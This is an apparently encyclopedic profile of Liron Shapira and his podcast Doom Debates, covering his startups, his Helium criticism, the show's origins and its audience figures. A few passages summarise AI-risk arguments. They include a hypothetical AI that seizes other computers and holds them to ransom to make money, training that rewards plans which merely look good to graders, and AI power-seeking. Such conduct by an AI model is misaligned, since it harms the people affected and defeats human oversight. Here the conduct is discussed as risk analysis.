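# Doom Debates: how Liron Shapira founded and built a podcast on AI extinction risk

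## Liron Shapira before the podcast: startups, startup criticism and LessWrong

Doom Debates is a podcast and YouTube channel about whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur, started it in June 2024 and hosts it. Much of the discussion is about P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Extinction by AI is an existential risk, which means any risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A large enough nuclear war is another example.

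Both terms are common on LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI risk. Members of the community around it, known as rationalists, try to reason explicitly with probabilities and evidence, and some like to settle disagreements with bets. Shapira had been reading Yudkowsky for about seventeen years when the show began, but he had spent his career on startups, and he first drew wide attention by attacking someone else's startup.

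### Slide, Quixey and Relationship Hero

Shapira worked as an engineer at Slide, which made applications for social networks, before founding Quixey, a search engine for mobile apps, with Tomer Kagan in 2009. Quixey tried to match a query to what an app could do. Xconomy's *Quixey's 'Power Search' Helps Users Weed Through Universe of Apps* uses red-eye correction as an example. Most of a hundred photo-editing apps could probably do it, but searching their descriptions for the phrase might turn up only four, because the others didn't mention the feature.

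Shapira was Quixey's chief science officer. He reasoned that $100 was a lot of money to a student but little compared with the more than $20,000 it cost to recruit an engineer. So in 2012 he set up a one-minute online coding puzzle. Quixey paid winners $100 on the spot and then asked whether they wanted a job. He told Y Combinator (2017), the startup investor and training programme, that Quixey hired seven engineers this way for $70,000 in all.

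Investors put more than $130 million into Quixey, and one of them, the Chinese internet company Alibaba, had a large part in its closure. According to Axios' *Behind the fall of Quixey* (2017), Alibaba led a $50 million round in October 2013 and a $60 million round in March 2015, the second at a reported valuation of $540 million before the new money. Between the rounds, Quixey signed a $100 million commercial contract with Alibaba, and the two fell out over it. By the summer of 2016, Quixey believed that Alibaba owed it about $37 million, while Alibaba held that Quixey had not met the terms. They settled for $10 million in cash and a $30 million secured loan, which gave Alibaba an effective veto over new investment. In February 2017, other existing investors agreed to put in about $10 million more, but Alibaba refused to allow it and Quixey closed.

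A veto like that only shuts down a company that needs the money. In 2016, Business Insider's *The young CEO of Quixey, a startup that raised over $84 million* relayed reports that Quixey was missing its internal sales targets, and the Mountain View Voice described disappointing revenue and a late switch from search to in-app advertising. Shapira's own Wellfound profile, *Liron Shapira*, dates his departure to 2016, before the shutdown and the layoffs of nearly 50 people.

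His next company came out of his own dating life. He used to ask a friend, Lior Gotesman, what to write to the women he met, and in 2017 the two turned this into a business. They called it WittyThumbs at first and soon renamed it Relationship Hero. It went through Y Combinator's summer 2017 programme and now sells sessions with relationship coaches. Y Combinator's *Relationship Hero* lists a team of 100, with Shapira still as chief executive. Income from the company later let him work on Doom Debates unpaid.

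### Asking for one example

In September 2019 Shapira published a series of posts on LessWrong about the habit of asking people for a specific example. The introduction, *Specificity* (2019), credits the habit to a 2012 post by Yudkowsky and to the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Shapira had attended one of these workshops.

*The Power to Demolish Bad Arguments* applies the habit to a conversation with a friend, "Steve", who says that a company called Acme exploits its workers by paying them too little. Shapira thinks it is a mistake to follow his instincts, which are to answer with economics and then to ask for a definition of "exploit", because Steve can keep answering one abstraction with another. So he asks Steve to picture one exploited worker. Steve describes a single father who lives from one pay cheque to the next and gets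 no paid holiday. Shapira asks what this man would do if Acme didn't exist, and Steve says he might be a cashier at McDonald's with three weeks of paid holiday a year. Shapira replies that, in that case, the man has given up a benefit worth perhaps 5% of his pay in exchange for flexible hours, which he might reasonably prefer. Steve says that this is just one story, and eventually admits that he simply thinks Acme is greedy.

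Shapira wrote both sides of this conversation, and a better-informed Steve would have chosen a better worker as his example. One reader liked the post but feared that it would convey the wrong spirit, and Shapira later cut passages that he had come to see as gratuitously unpleasant. The method is more modest than the title suggests. It tests only whether the speaker has a definite claim in mind, so a made-up example will do.

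Two days later, in Shapira (2019), *The Power to Judge Startup Ideas*, he applied the same question to companies. He guessed that about 80% of early startups have no specific user in mind, and he asked founders for what he called a Value Prop Story, in four steps. For Relationship Hero he filled them in like this:

1. A specific person has a specific problem: a man of 23 can't get a date.
2. He makes his best effort with what exists: he uses the dating app Tinder on his own.
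3. The problem remains: an hour a day on the app gets him one date every two months.
4. The product makes his life better: coaches guide him through his messages, and he gets a date each week.

The numbers are invented, which the rules allow. Shapira's example of a company that failed was Golden, which hoped to rival Wikipedia and had raised $5 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and other investors. On Twitter, Shapira asked its founder, Jude Gomila, to name one use for which Golden was better than an existing site would have been if the same effort had gone into writing for that site. Gomila replied with a list of features and some sample pages. The first two pages covered a genus of bacteria and a biotechnology company, and Wikipedia had an article on each.

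Readers objected in the comments, and Shapira conceded that Golden's plan to host articles on subjects Wikipedia rejects as too obscure passed his test. A harder objection concerned companies that win by doing the same thing as their rivals slightly better in twenty ways, as food delivery and bike-sharing firms seem to. No single story captures that advantage, so a strict test will wrongly fail them. But if "our app will be nicer to use" counts as a story, every startup passes. Shapira and the commenters never really settled how strict the test should be.

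A reader then asked about Quixey, pointing out that a phone holds about a hundred apps, while a person visits that many web pages in a few days, so app search could never bring in much advertising money. Shapira agreed that "Liron_2009 was super wrong". But Quixey would have passed his test, because the red-eye search is a good Value Prop Story. A commenter under the Mountain View Voice report described a similar experience, in which Quixey found a page of alternatives to one expensive app. The test can identify a company with no users in mind, but Quixey's problem was having too few such users to support the company, which the test can't predict.

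### Helium

From 2021 Shapira applied the question to cryptocurrency companies, and in particular to claims that blockchains had uses beyond money. A blockchain is a shared ledger, kept by many computers with no central authority, with the special property that nobody can spend the same token twice. He argued that this matters for a currency and for almost nothing else. If a token represented ownership of his house and a thief stole it, he would still go to the police, and their decision would count for more than the ledger entry. The economics writer Noah Smith, who discussed this argument in *Blockchains, dollarization, and capital flight* (2022), leaned towards disagreeing because he thought that people have usually found uses for new technologies and that betting against them is a bad idea.

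Shapira had made money from the cryptocurrency industry he was attacking. He bought Bitcoin early and profited, but by his own estimate lost most of the gain in trading. He also invested early in the exchange Coinbase and made $6 million over ten years. He called this total luck, because he would have sold sooner but could not for most of that time.

Helium was the favorite example of blockchain's defenders. People bought radio "hotspots" for around $500 and plugged them in at home. The hotspots relayed short messages from devices such as pet trackers and flood sensors to the internet. Owners earned a token called HNT, which they could sell. Customers destroyed HNT to get data credits, each worth $0.00001, and used these to pay for traffic.

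On 26 July 2022 Shapira posted a Twitter thread comparing the $365 million that investors led by Andreessen Horowitz had put into Helium, the $250 million that ordinary people had spent on hotspots, and Helium's revenue of about $6,500 a month. The revenue figure came from the newsletter The Generalist, and DSHR's Blog's *Helium* (2022) quotes the derivation. Much of the spending on data credits came from Helium's own growth, because every new hotspot used up credits when it registered. Excluding registrations, location claims and payment processing, the total for June was $6,561. Shapira loosely called this "total revenue", but it was only the revenue from customers moving data, which is the relevant measure of demand for the network.

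At $500 apiece, $250 million buys 500,000 hotspots, roughly the number the New York Times had reported that February. The $6,561 brought in that month therefore works out to 1.3 cents per hotspot. Owners on Helium's Reddit forum were complaining that their earnings had dropped to $20 a month from the $100 they expected. Shapira answered that about one cent of the $20 came from use of the network, and that the other $19.99 was a temporary subsidy paid for by investment in the network's growth and speculation on the token.

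Stacey Higginbotham, a journalist who covers connected devices on her site Stacey on IoT, reported that Amir Haleem, chief executive of Nova Labs, the company behind Helium, did not refute the number. One of Helium's investors confirmed the figures and said the customer base would take time to build, Fortune reported in *Hotspot producer Helium is considering a new blockchain* (Schwartz, 2022).

Higginbotham herself thought the figure was less damning than it looked. She disclosed that she had run a hotspot since 2020 and had sold about $20,000 of HNT in 2021. She argued that Helium is deliberately cheap. A sensor that reports every five minutes sends about 105,000 messages a year, which cost $1.05 on Helium and $8.64 with a cellular provider she used for comparison. Revenue at such prices stays tiny until hundreds of millions of devices join.

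Her arithmetic also shows how far off that was. June's traffic was equivalent to about 75,000 sensors on the five-minute schedule, far fewer than the number of hotspots. For usage fees alone to pay half a million owners $20 a month, the network would need around 115 million such sensors. Higginbotham also recognized that too few compatible devices existed, that buyers found them hard to get online, and that owners who had expected $50 a week might not keep their hotspots running for $4. She explained well why the revenue was small, but she did not refute Shapira's main point that the owners' income did not come from customers.

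The thread prompted reporters to investigate Helium. The scooter company Lime told Mashable that it had no relationship with Helium beyond a brief test in 2019, though Helium had advertised it as a client for years, and Salesforce told The Verge much the same. At the end of August Helium proposed moving from its own blockchain to another, Solana. Shapira told Schwartz that a central server would do the job best. This argument is weaker than his one about revenue. Helium had adopted a token in 2017 because it thought more people would host hotspots if they could earn cryptocurrency, and hundreds of thousands of people then did. The token recruited hosts very well, but it brought in hardly any customers, and the hosts bore much of the cost.

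By November 2022, HNT had lost 95% of its peak value, in a year when cryptocurrencies generally fell. *Molly White Reviews Blockchain Book* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the critic Molly White, who wrote that hotspots had long since stopped earning enough to break even. She was reviewing a book by Chris Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz, who still presented Helium as a success.

### From LessWrong to AI risk

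Shapira found Yudkowsky's posts in 2007, as a student of 19 or 20 who thought he had finished with philosophy because he had worked out that God wasn't real. The posts persuaded him that evolution had not shaped the brain to form accurate beliefs and that reasoning well took practice. Yudkowsky also warned in them that AI was likely to kill everyone. Shapira says in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* that in 2009 he sat next to Yudkowsky, who worked better with company, for about eight weekly sessions. His profile lists him as an adviser to the Center for Applied Rationality and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI risk organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. He has donated to both.

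For fifteen years AI extinction risk didn't feel urgent to Shapira, because he thought there were decades left. ChatGPT changed that at the end of 2022, because he thought it could reason flexibly and grasp what words meant. He admits that others saw this coming years earlier.

The fullest record of his views before the show is a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee, which Shapira later republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*. He put his P(doom) at 50% by 2040, but called this a ballpark figure that could also be given as 10% to 90%. He argued that a decision needs a single number, even one that averages over very different futures, such as one where governments stop AI development and one where everybody races ahead. He answered the charge that he had made the number up by saying that most people would find 0.01% obviously too low, and that somewhere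 above it was a rough figure nobody could improve on much. This argument counts against very small numbers, but it would support an estimate of 5% equally well. Shapira more or less accepted this, and was content for the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, who had just given 10%, to keep that estimate.

Shapira expected trouble once AI systems could plan better than the people grading them. He said GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, behaved well because a human expert could tell its good answers from its bad ones. When graders can no longer do that, he argued, training rewards plans that merely look good to them. Jaffee objected that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Shapira agreed for protein folding, but not for a hundred lines of complicated code that would act in the real world, where even specifying what you want is hard. When Jaffee asked for empirical evidence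 that current training methods would break down, Shapira said the question limited the kinds of argument he could use, and he returned to the logic.

Jaffee also asked Shapira which request would turn a chatbot into something that ends the world, which was in effect Shapira's own question from 2019. Shapira said at first that the request didn't matter much, then gave an example. A user asks for a program that makes money, and a sufficiently capable system works out that the program would make more if it improved itself, took over other computers and held them to ransom. This story is specific enough to meet the standard he set for Steve and for startup founders, though by his own rules that shows only that the claim makes sense.

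Shapira said he would change his mind if progress was slow, or if an AI beat humans at pursuing goals in general but did not "foom", the rationalists' word for an AI rapidly improving itself to far beyond human ability. He saw a low estimate from a panel of expert forecasters as a reason to lower his own by only a few points. He suspected that such forecasters would also have failed to predict the collapse of the blockchain business. He gave that collapse a 99% probability, and when Jaffee asked where the number came from, he restated his prediction without giving a source.

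Crypto came up once more when they discussed a proposal to keep advanced AI safe by having two systems argue in front of a human judge. Shapira was doubtful, because he had watched intelligent people in the technology industry fail to convince each other about blockchains until the money ran out. Even so, he had debated AI risk himself that year with the programmer George Hotz, several people who want AI development to go faster, and the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks AI will be fairly easy to control. He told Jaffee that he could now argue Pope's side convincingly but still wasn't persuaded by it.

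## Why Shapira started the show, and the doubts raised at the launch

Theo Jaffee introduced Shapira in December 2023 as one of Twitter's most prominent advocates for AI safety. Six months later, Shapira had his own show. He later described how he came to start it in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), a talk to the Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco programme for people who make videos and posts about AI safety. He seems to have put at least one event in the wrong place in that account.

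### Tweets, debates and protests

When ChatGPT was new, several of Shapira's warnings on Twitter spread widely. In one, he pointed out that Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, put his P(doom) at 50%. Shapira thinks these posts worked because people were new to the subject. By 2026, he said, most people on Twitter had settled on a position, and tweets like that no longer swayed them.

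In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, known for his hacking and self-driving software, on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. The debate frustrated Miessler (2023), who wrote in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* that 90% of such discussions are heat. He wanted the two men to take one disagreement at a time, hear both sides and decide whether they had settled it before moving on. Shapira debated Hotz soon afterwards in an X Space, a live audio conversation on Twitter, and some listeners told him he had done better than Yudkowsky. This surprised him, and he began to think he might be good at debating. Those listeners were judging who won, though, which is a different standard from Miessler's.

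In September he joined another X Space to argue with several effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who hold that speeding up technology is the best thing for humanity. The best known called himself Based Beff Jezos. That December, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer and co-founder of the AI startup Extropic. The argument lasted nearly four hours and ranged from whether an AI could rapidly improve itself to how hard it would be to switch one off. Shapira put the recording on his show two years later. In his notes to *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), he wrote that the evening helped him realise that debating AI doom was his calling.

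He also led chants through a megaphone at protests with PauseAI, a volunteer organisation that wants an international treaty to pause advanced AI development. He was still a member after the show began. The 2024 episode notes collected in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* direct listeners to PauseAI's chat server, which had a channel for the show. In October 2024 he interviewed two leaders of StopAI, a separate group whose members had blocked the entrances to OpenAI's office and let the police arrest them. He made clear in the notes that he was not a member of StopAI.

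In his talk, Shapira also says he made two mainstream appearances before the launch, with the television host Dr. Phil and on Jubilee, a YouTube channel that films groups of people who disagree. He gives no date for Jubilee. The Dr. Phil conversation probably came later than he remembers, because Doom Debates' *Sitemap* lists it after about thirty other posts and shortly before an episode of 18 September 2024. He may have recorded it some time before posting it, but it is poor evidence for what led him to start the show.

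Shapira says the last straw was hearing guests on other people's podcasts, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, dismiss the danger by saying that AI is just maths, while the hosts nodded along. He had no platform to answer them. He also admits that he likes the attention and that making the show, which he was doing unpaid, doesn't feel like work.

### The launch in June 2024

The podcast appeared nine days before the YouTube channel. Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* dates the first episode to 10 June 2024. The guest, Kelvin Santos, argued that economic competition would keep AI systems well enough behaved. He thought people and AIs might share money systems built on cryptocurrency, which could let humans keep some property even if the AIs' goals diverged from theirs. Shapira called this wishful thinking. He expected the first uncontrollable AI to see that humans were dodos, both stupid and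 bound for extinction.

On 12 June he published an episode explaining why he was starting the show, whom he wanted to debate, what the format would be and what credentials he had. He also discussed whether a "rational" person like him was really in a religious cult, an objection no one had yet made to the show. He published a replay of the Hotz debate on 17 June and opened the YouTube channel on 19 June.

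Shapira had planned the show as a video version of his Twitter arguments, with whoever messaged him, and most of his early opponents were little known. One was a pseudonymous listener called RJ. Another, Rob, thought a superintelligent AI would never attack humanity because it would wait for a 100% chance of success.

His ambitions grew once better-known people agreed to come on, starting in July with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had debated Yudkowsky about AI in 2008, and his P(doom) is below 1%. Shapira prepared by arguing Hanson's side against a fellow doomer, an exercise called an Ideological Turing Test, which is based on the idea that you understand a position only if you can make the case for it. After debating Hanson and a few other prominent guests, he concluded that they were no better at debating than he was, and that he might as well aim for the most powerful people in the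 field.

### The case for the show

Shapira's reasons, taken from the talk and from his 2026 appeal for donations, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, come down to four premises:

1. AI is likely to cause human extinction, and soon.
2. Prominent people deny this in public and go unchallenged.
3. There is no standing forum where they would have to defend their views.
4. A popular forum of that kind would change public opinion, and then policy.

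In the talk his estimate for the first was still about 50%, as in 2023. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI that thinks better than any human, within about two years and probably not more than ten. In a conference session in June 2026, which he published as *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026), he split the claim into three parts: godlike AI is coming soon; we won't align the first such systems, that is, give them goals that are safe for us; and even with aligned systems, the world would settle into a lethal equilibrium. Audience members took turns challenging him on each part. To reject his conclusion, an optimist has to refute either the first part or both of the others, because aligned AI doesn't save anyone if the third part is true. But the show can be justified without accepting his conclusion, since a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to want a proper debate.

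Shapira has plenty of examples for the second premise. In the first two months he answered the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose arguments he found shallow, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who described AI as little more than statistical models and simulations. Casado had been speaking on *The Cognitive Revolution*, however, whose friendly host, Nathan Labenz, takes the danger seriously. Labenz later left a message supporting Shapira's show in which he wrote that "any reasonable p(doom) is way too high to ignore".

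On the third, Shapira acknowledges that the Oxford Union and Munk Debates, a Canadian series, already hold debates, and that Munk staged one on AI in 2023. He thinks this is far too little for a question on which so many able people disagree. He credits only one other host, John Sherman of the podcast *For Humanity*, with stating plainly that P(doom) is high, and he doesn't consider Sherman much of a debater. The difficulty is with "have to", since Shapira can't force anyone to appear. He has invited Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on Twitter and heard nothing back. He hopes the show will become so prominent that turning it down is embarrassing. Until then, it can only host people who want to debate, so it can't hold anyone to account.

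The fourth premise seems the weakest. Shapira expects that once the show is popular, people in power will conclude that it represents the public and make policy accordingly. But people who choose to watch a show about doom are not a representative sample of the public, and a politician who wanted to know what voters thought could look at a poll. The first premise also makes the fourth harder to meet, because if superintelligence is two years away, the show has little time to build a mass audience. Shapira told the fellows that his show was at about 1% of where it needed to be, but that 1% might be halfway because audiences grow exponentially. That would be true if the show began at 0.01% and keeps growing at the same rate.

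The message may also harm the people it convinces. In a 2025 joint episode with the rationalist podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, its co-host Eneasz Brodski told Shapira he had seen people become convinced of doom and then find it harder to live their lives. Shapira asked whether he would snap his fingers to give 95% of the world a P(doom) of 95%, and Brodski said he might not. His worry has some force even if Shapira is right about the politics, because people would be distressed well before the treaty was signed, and it may never be.

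### From "imminent extinction" to a forum

In June 2024 Shapira described the show as a catalogue of the stops where people get off the "doom train", meaning the points at which they stop following the argument for extinction. The show's formal mission, which first appears in MyPodcastData's copy of the episode notes on 25 September, was to "raise mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" and "build the social infrastructure ...". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.

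In February 2026 Shapira gave the fellows the same two aims in softer words: to raise awareness of existential risk and to raise the level of discussion about it. The 2024 text still appeared below the published transcript. By August Shapira wrote that the mission was to "lower P(Doom) via a media institution" offering discussion and debate that a mainstream audience could follow. On the Doom Debates fundraising page that autumn, the mission was to be "a popular mainstream-accessible forum" for discussing the risk, and lowering P(doom) had moved to the explanation underneath.

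The 2024 version was odd for a debate show because it committed the show to publicising one side's conclusion. A sceptic could appear on the forum of 2026 without seeming to endorse anything. In the August version, "lower P(Doom)" has to mean reducing the actual danger, not anyone's estimate of it, since Shapira spends much of his time trying to raise his guests' P(doom). Nobody can measure whether a podcast has reduced that danger. Popularity is much easier to measure, but in the original case it was only a means of changing policy, and by the autumn it was part of the mission.

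### Michaël Trazzi's objections

In about August 2024, when the YouTube channel was two months old, another podcaster, Michaël Trazzi, questioned Shapira at length on the Doom Debates page on Manifund, a site where projects raise donations. Trazzi was sympathetic. He had seen Shapira debate Hotz, Jaffee and Verdon and thought Shapira had the patience for the show. He asked for the reasoning behind the audience targets and had some doubts about the idea itself.

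He disliked the name because he thought framing the subject as doomers against non-doomers might make people see it as an adversarial apocalyptic cult instead of a technical field. Shapira agreed that this was a fair point and added that people who work on policy don't take the word "doom" seriously. He kept the name because he found it authentic and catchy, and because for the moment he mainly wanted to keep himself and his early audience enthusiastic. He said he would reconsider when his audience reached the next order of magnitude, and suggested that at 50,000 listens per episode he might switch to something like "AI Safety Roundtable".

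This postpones the objection for longer than it sounds, because recent episodes were averaging 1,400 views and 50,000 was about 35 times that. If the name puts off the serious guests who would bring in a larger audience, it also delays the point when he promised to consider changing it. Shapira has since made the show more playful. By February 2026 its slogan was "What's your P(Doom)?", robots performed its theme song, and he sometimes dressed up as a "Logic Cop" to point out a guest's fallacies.

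Trazzi also thought that Shapira's debate with Verdon about Verdon's startup might have backfired. Shapira kept repeating a question about "inputs / outputs", an approach that resembled the one he had used on startup founders since 2019. Trazzi considered the question fair, but it didn't show the audience that Shapira was engaging with Verdon's plan, and people on Twitter criticised him for it. This was probably a different conversation from the one in September 2023, which was about AI risk and took place before the public knew who Verdon was.

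Shapira answered that he considered it his worst debate and that every episode of Doom Debates was better. He didn't say what he had changed, but the Hanson debate the month before supports him to some extent. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira reported that critical listeners had the opposite complaint, that he asked Hanson so much about his worldview that the debate came off more like an interview. He told Trazzi that he tries to use Double Crux, a rationalist technique close to what Miessler had asked for, in which two people look for the claim that would change each of their minds if it turned out differently.

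After watching more videos, Trazzi remarked that most of them were reaction episodes, in which Shapira plays and answers someone's existing interview or article without that person present. This was true of the latest five posts, which were all reactions, but not quite true of the whole summer. Judging by the titles in the Doom Debates sitemap, Shapira had by then published about eight debates and eight reactions, along with some question sessions and preparation for Hanson.

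Shapira gave several reasons for making reaction episodes. They are easy to produce because the structure already exists. He can feature prominent people without persuading them to debate him, and their names bring in viewers who search for them on YouTube. He can often argue better when he doesn't have to think in real time. Listeners also kept asking for these episodes because they too were tired of hearing bad arguments go unanswered. He planned to release two reaction or solo episodes a week and one debate every two weeks, until he could attract enough good guests to drop the reactions.

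This is a convincing account of how a small channel grows. But a reaction episode has the same fault that Shapira finds in other podcasts, because one person makes his case and nobody present disagrees. Trazzi suggested that a reaction might lead to a debate, and sometimes it did. On 18 September 2024 Shapira answered a video by the hosts of *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a popular AI podcast. One of them, Keith Duggar, came on the show three weeks later, and the notes in MyPodcastData mark the minute when Shapira concedes a point to him. But the YouTuber David Shapiro agreed to a debate and then changed his mind, so Shapira made a second reaction episode about him instead.

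Trazzi's last question was what viewers were supposed to do once the show had persuaded them. He guessed that most would not be technical, so the show's goal might be to build support for legislation or send people to PauseAI, and he asked for data on either. Shapira agreed that both were important measures of success and promised to run surveys and count how many people the show referred to PauseAI's chat server.

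A French YouTuber at the Frame Fellowship asked Shapira nearly the same thing in February 2026. Shapira said that viewers could write to their representatives, join a protest or talk to people they knew, but that he didn't know which single action would do the most good. He said sharing the show was one of the most efficient. The statistics he presented that day covered the audience's size, make-up and donations, but he had no survey of whether anyone had changed their mind. It is reasonable not to recommend an action he isn't sure about, but a year and a half after Trazzi asked, it was still mostly a hope that watching the show would lead to changes in policy.

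Trazzi decided to donate anyway. The videos were getting good engagement, Shapira was posting regularly, and Trazzi had changed his mind about the reaction episodes, which he now thought filled a gap. He gave "some amount" to show support and said he might give more as he saw more evidence. He would have preferred less about "optimizers" and "paperclips", common examples in older writing on AI risk, and more about how the language models of the time could become dangerous. Jaffee had pressed Shapira on a similar point the year before.

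## Episodes, audience and influence, 2024 to 2026

Shapira kept up the pace that had impressed Trazzi. The Doom Debates sitemap lists 54 posts for 2024, about one every four days from the June launch. By early June 2026, Play Podcasts counted 167 episodes, 42 of them released since January, again about one every four days. The 167 episodes came to roughly 230 hours of audio, and half ran longer than an hour and 17 minutes.

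The 2026 episode count slightly overstates the show's output. Of the twenty episodes from 7 April to 2 June, one was a trailer for a debate on another channel, one was Jaffee's interview from 2023, one returned to Shapira's 2024 criticism of Martin Casado, and one explained how to apply to a grant fund. Six were livestreams. In the other ten, Shapira talked to guests, and he billed five of these as debates. He had told Trazzi that he would drop reaction episodes once he could attract enough guests, and by that spring he had mostly dropped them.

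The livestreams became weekly in May 2026. They run for up to two and a half hours and mix AI news with calls from viewers. On 22 May, for example, Shapira took one call about whether his argument for doom was effective and another about "brain rot", and admitted losing $10,000. He also began interviewing strangers in the street. In June, audience members took turns challenging him at LessOnline, a conference for LessWrong readers and bloggers, in a format taken from Jubilee's "Surrounded".

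### The Doom Train

Shapira nearly called the show *Doom Train*, after the stops where people get off his argument for extinction. On *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, Shapira listed the main claims that a passenger has to accept to reach the end:

1. Superintelligence is coming soon. Robin Hanson gets off here, because he can imagine another hundred years without it.
2. There is plenty of room above human intelligence. Some people can't picture what it would mean to be much smarter than Einstein.
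3. A very intelligent AI need not be moral. This follows from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
4. Such an AI will probably seek power, because power is useful for nearly any goal. The usual name for this is instrumental convergence. People who get off here expect AIs to be more easygoing.
5. We won't manage to align it in time. Shapira associates this stop with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in his account accepts that alignment will take work but expects people to do it.

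In early 2026 Shapira took Destiny, a streamer known for political debates, through his whole argument. Destiny's fans then wanted to debate Shapira too, and he published his debate with them on 26 February. Shapira told the Frame fellows that debating Destiny needed little preparation, because his notes were mainly the argument he puts to everybody and he only had to find out where Destiny disagreed. For Noah Smith, he listened to thousands of words of Smith's posts on AI and outlined what to ask him.

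Using the same list each time makes guests easy to compare, but they have to answer yes or no about beliefs that come in degrees. Suppose a guest gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. She never has an obvious reason to get off, yet the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. Shapira's own estimates have the same structure. He puts P(doom) at 50% by 2040, but at about 75% if somebody definitely builds an AI that is better than people at steering events. Together these imply a one in three chance that nobody builds it by 2040, whether because of a pause or slow progress, so he has real doubts at Hanson's stop too.

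Brodski complained that he was tired of going through every stop in every episode, and suggested spending the time on the one or two that mattered most to each guest. Shapira thought this was a good point and said he might try to find out beforehand which those were.

### Who comes on, and who doesn't

The guests have become much better known. Hanson came on in July 2024, and by the end of that year Shapira had also debated the chemist Lee Cronin and Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large following on Twitter. In 2025 he hosted Vitalik Buterin, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive. Other guests that year were the physicist Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House. Noah Smith and the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt had appeared by the time of the Frame talk in February 2026. Daniel Holz, who chairs the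 organisation behind the Doomsday Clock, came on later that month.

The best example of a reaction episode leading to a debate is Shapira's criticism, in the summer of 2024, of a video by Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who also talks about AI on YouTube. Israetel later came on the show to debate him, in what Shapira described in 2025 as his most popular episode. He returned in May 2026.

Yudkowsky is also on the guest list, but his interview ran on a separate channel of Shapira's, as did his debate with an unnamed director of an AI lab. Shapira (2026) promoted the debate on a livestream by asking who had paid $10,000 to take part.

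About one in ten of the people Shapira invites agree to come, though he told the fellows that the rate was rising. When he sees two people arguing on Twitter, he interrupts and asks them to continue on the show. He and his producer also post pictures that look like trading cards, with the invitee's photograph and the word "Invited", and encourage a hundred people to like them. As of that February, the tactic had not worked on Altman or Amodei. Shapira also named Marc Andreessen, Steven Pinker and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as guests he still wanted.

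A 10% acceptance rate is quite good for a small show that invites guests to debate, but the people Shapira started it to challenge can still decline without consequence.

### The audience

All the audience figures below come from Shapira. Most are from Doom Debates' fundraising page on Manifund, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, where he answered Trazzi and has since posted updates. A watch hour is one hour of viewing on the channel, as YouTube counts it.

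| Date | Audience | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 640 subscribers; 25,600 views and 5,800 watch hours in the first two months; 1,400 views per recent episode | Doom Debates |
| Around mid-2025 | 5,000 views per episode | Doom Debates |
| Summer 2025 | Just over 30,000 watch hours a month | Shapira |
| Late 2025 | 40,000 views a month | Doom Debates |
| February 2026 | About 2,000 watch hours per video, with one or two videos a week | Shapira |
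| August 2026 | Over 20,000 watch hours and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month | Shapira |

In the first two months, people watched for an average of 13 and a half minutes, or about 15% of an episode. That came to roughly 2,900 watch hours a month. The August 2026 figure, two years later, is about seven times higher, but all of that growth seems to have come in the first year.

In the summer of 2025 Shapira told Brodski that watch hours were doubling about every three months. This is consistent with his figures, which rose from 2,900 to 30,000 hours a month in about eleven months, a little over three doublings. He added that four more doublings would establish the show as a popular podcast. At the same rate, it would have reached 480,000 hours a month by the summer of 2026. It had somewhat over 20,000, which looks like a fall from 30,000.

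The fall may be smaller than it looks. If the 30,000 hours and the 40,000 views described typical months, the average view would have lasted 45 minutes, more than three times as long as in 2024. The summer figure seems more likely to have come from an unusually good month, perhaps because of the Israetel debate. The Yudkowsky videos may also count towards the other channel. Still, it's hard to find growth on YouTube after mid-2025, roughly when Shapira hired a full-time producer.

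The audio podcast has done better. In August 2024 each episode got about 60 downloads, and Shapira had released eight in four weeks, so the monthly total was around 500. Monthly downloads have since grown at least twentyfold, to over 10,000. But a download doesn't show that anybody listened, and 10,000 is still few for a podcast that releases about eight episodes a month.

Shapira had told Trazzi that his target was 10,000 YouTube subscribers by the end of 2024. He thought this would take one or two unusually popular episodes, such as a thorough takedown of Andreessen. He was celebrating his first 1,000 subscribers that autumn, so he almost certainly missed the target. His long-term goal was 250,000 views per episode, a figure he took from Rob Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety. The 5,000 views he reported in 2025 were 2% of that.

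He also told Trazzi that the project "will not have gone as hoped" if viewership grew by less than 50% in any twelve-month period before he had 250,000 subscribers. In that case, he might work on it less or settle for serving a smaller niche. The show had 30,000 watch hours in mid-2025, so it needed 45,000 a year later. The later figure was "over 20,000", so the show almost certainly failed the test on watch hours, the measure Shapira had recommended to Brodski. It might pass on podcast downloads, but in 2024 he had dismissed those as not amounting to much.

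Shapira did not cut back, and in the August 2026 appeal he wrote that the show was well placed to grow by 10 to 100 times within one to three years because he expected a surge of mainstream interest in AI extinction. At the average rate of the previous two years, tenfold growth would take about two years and five months, and hundredfold growth nearly five years. At the most recent year's rate, the show would never reach either. The written appeal gives the current figures without the previous summer's, so a donor would have no reason to suspect that growth had stalled.

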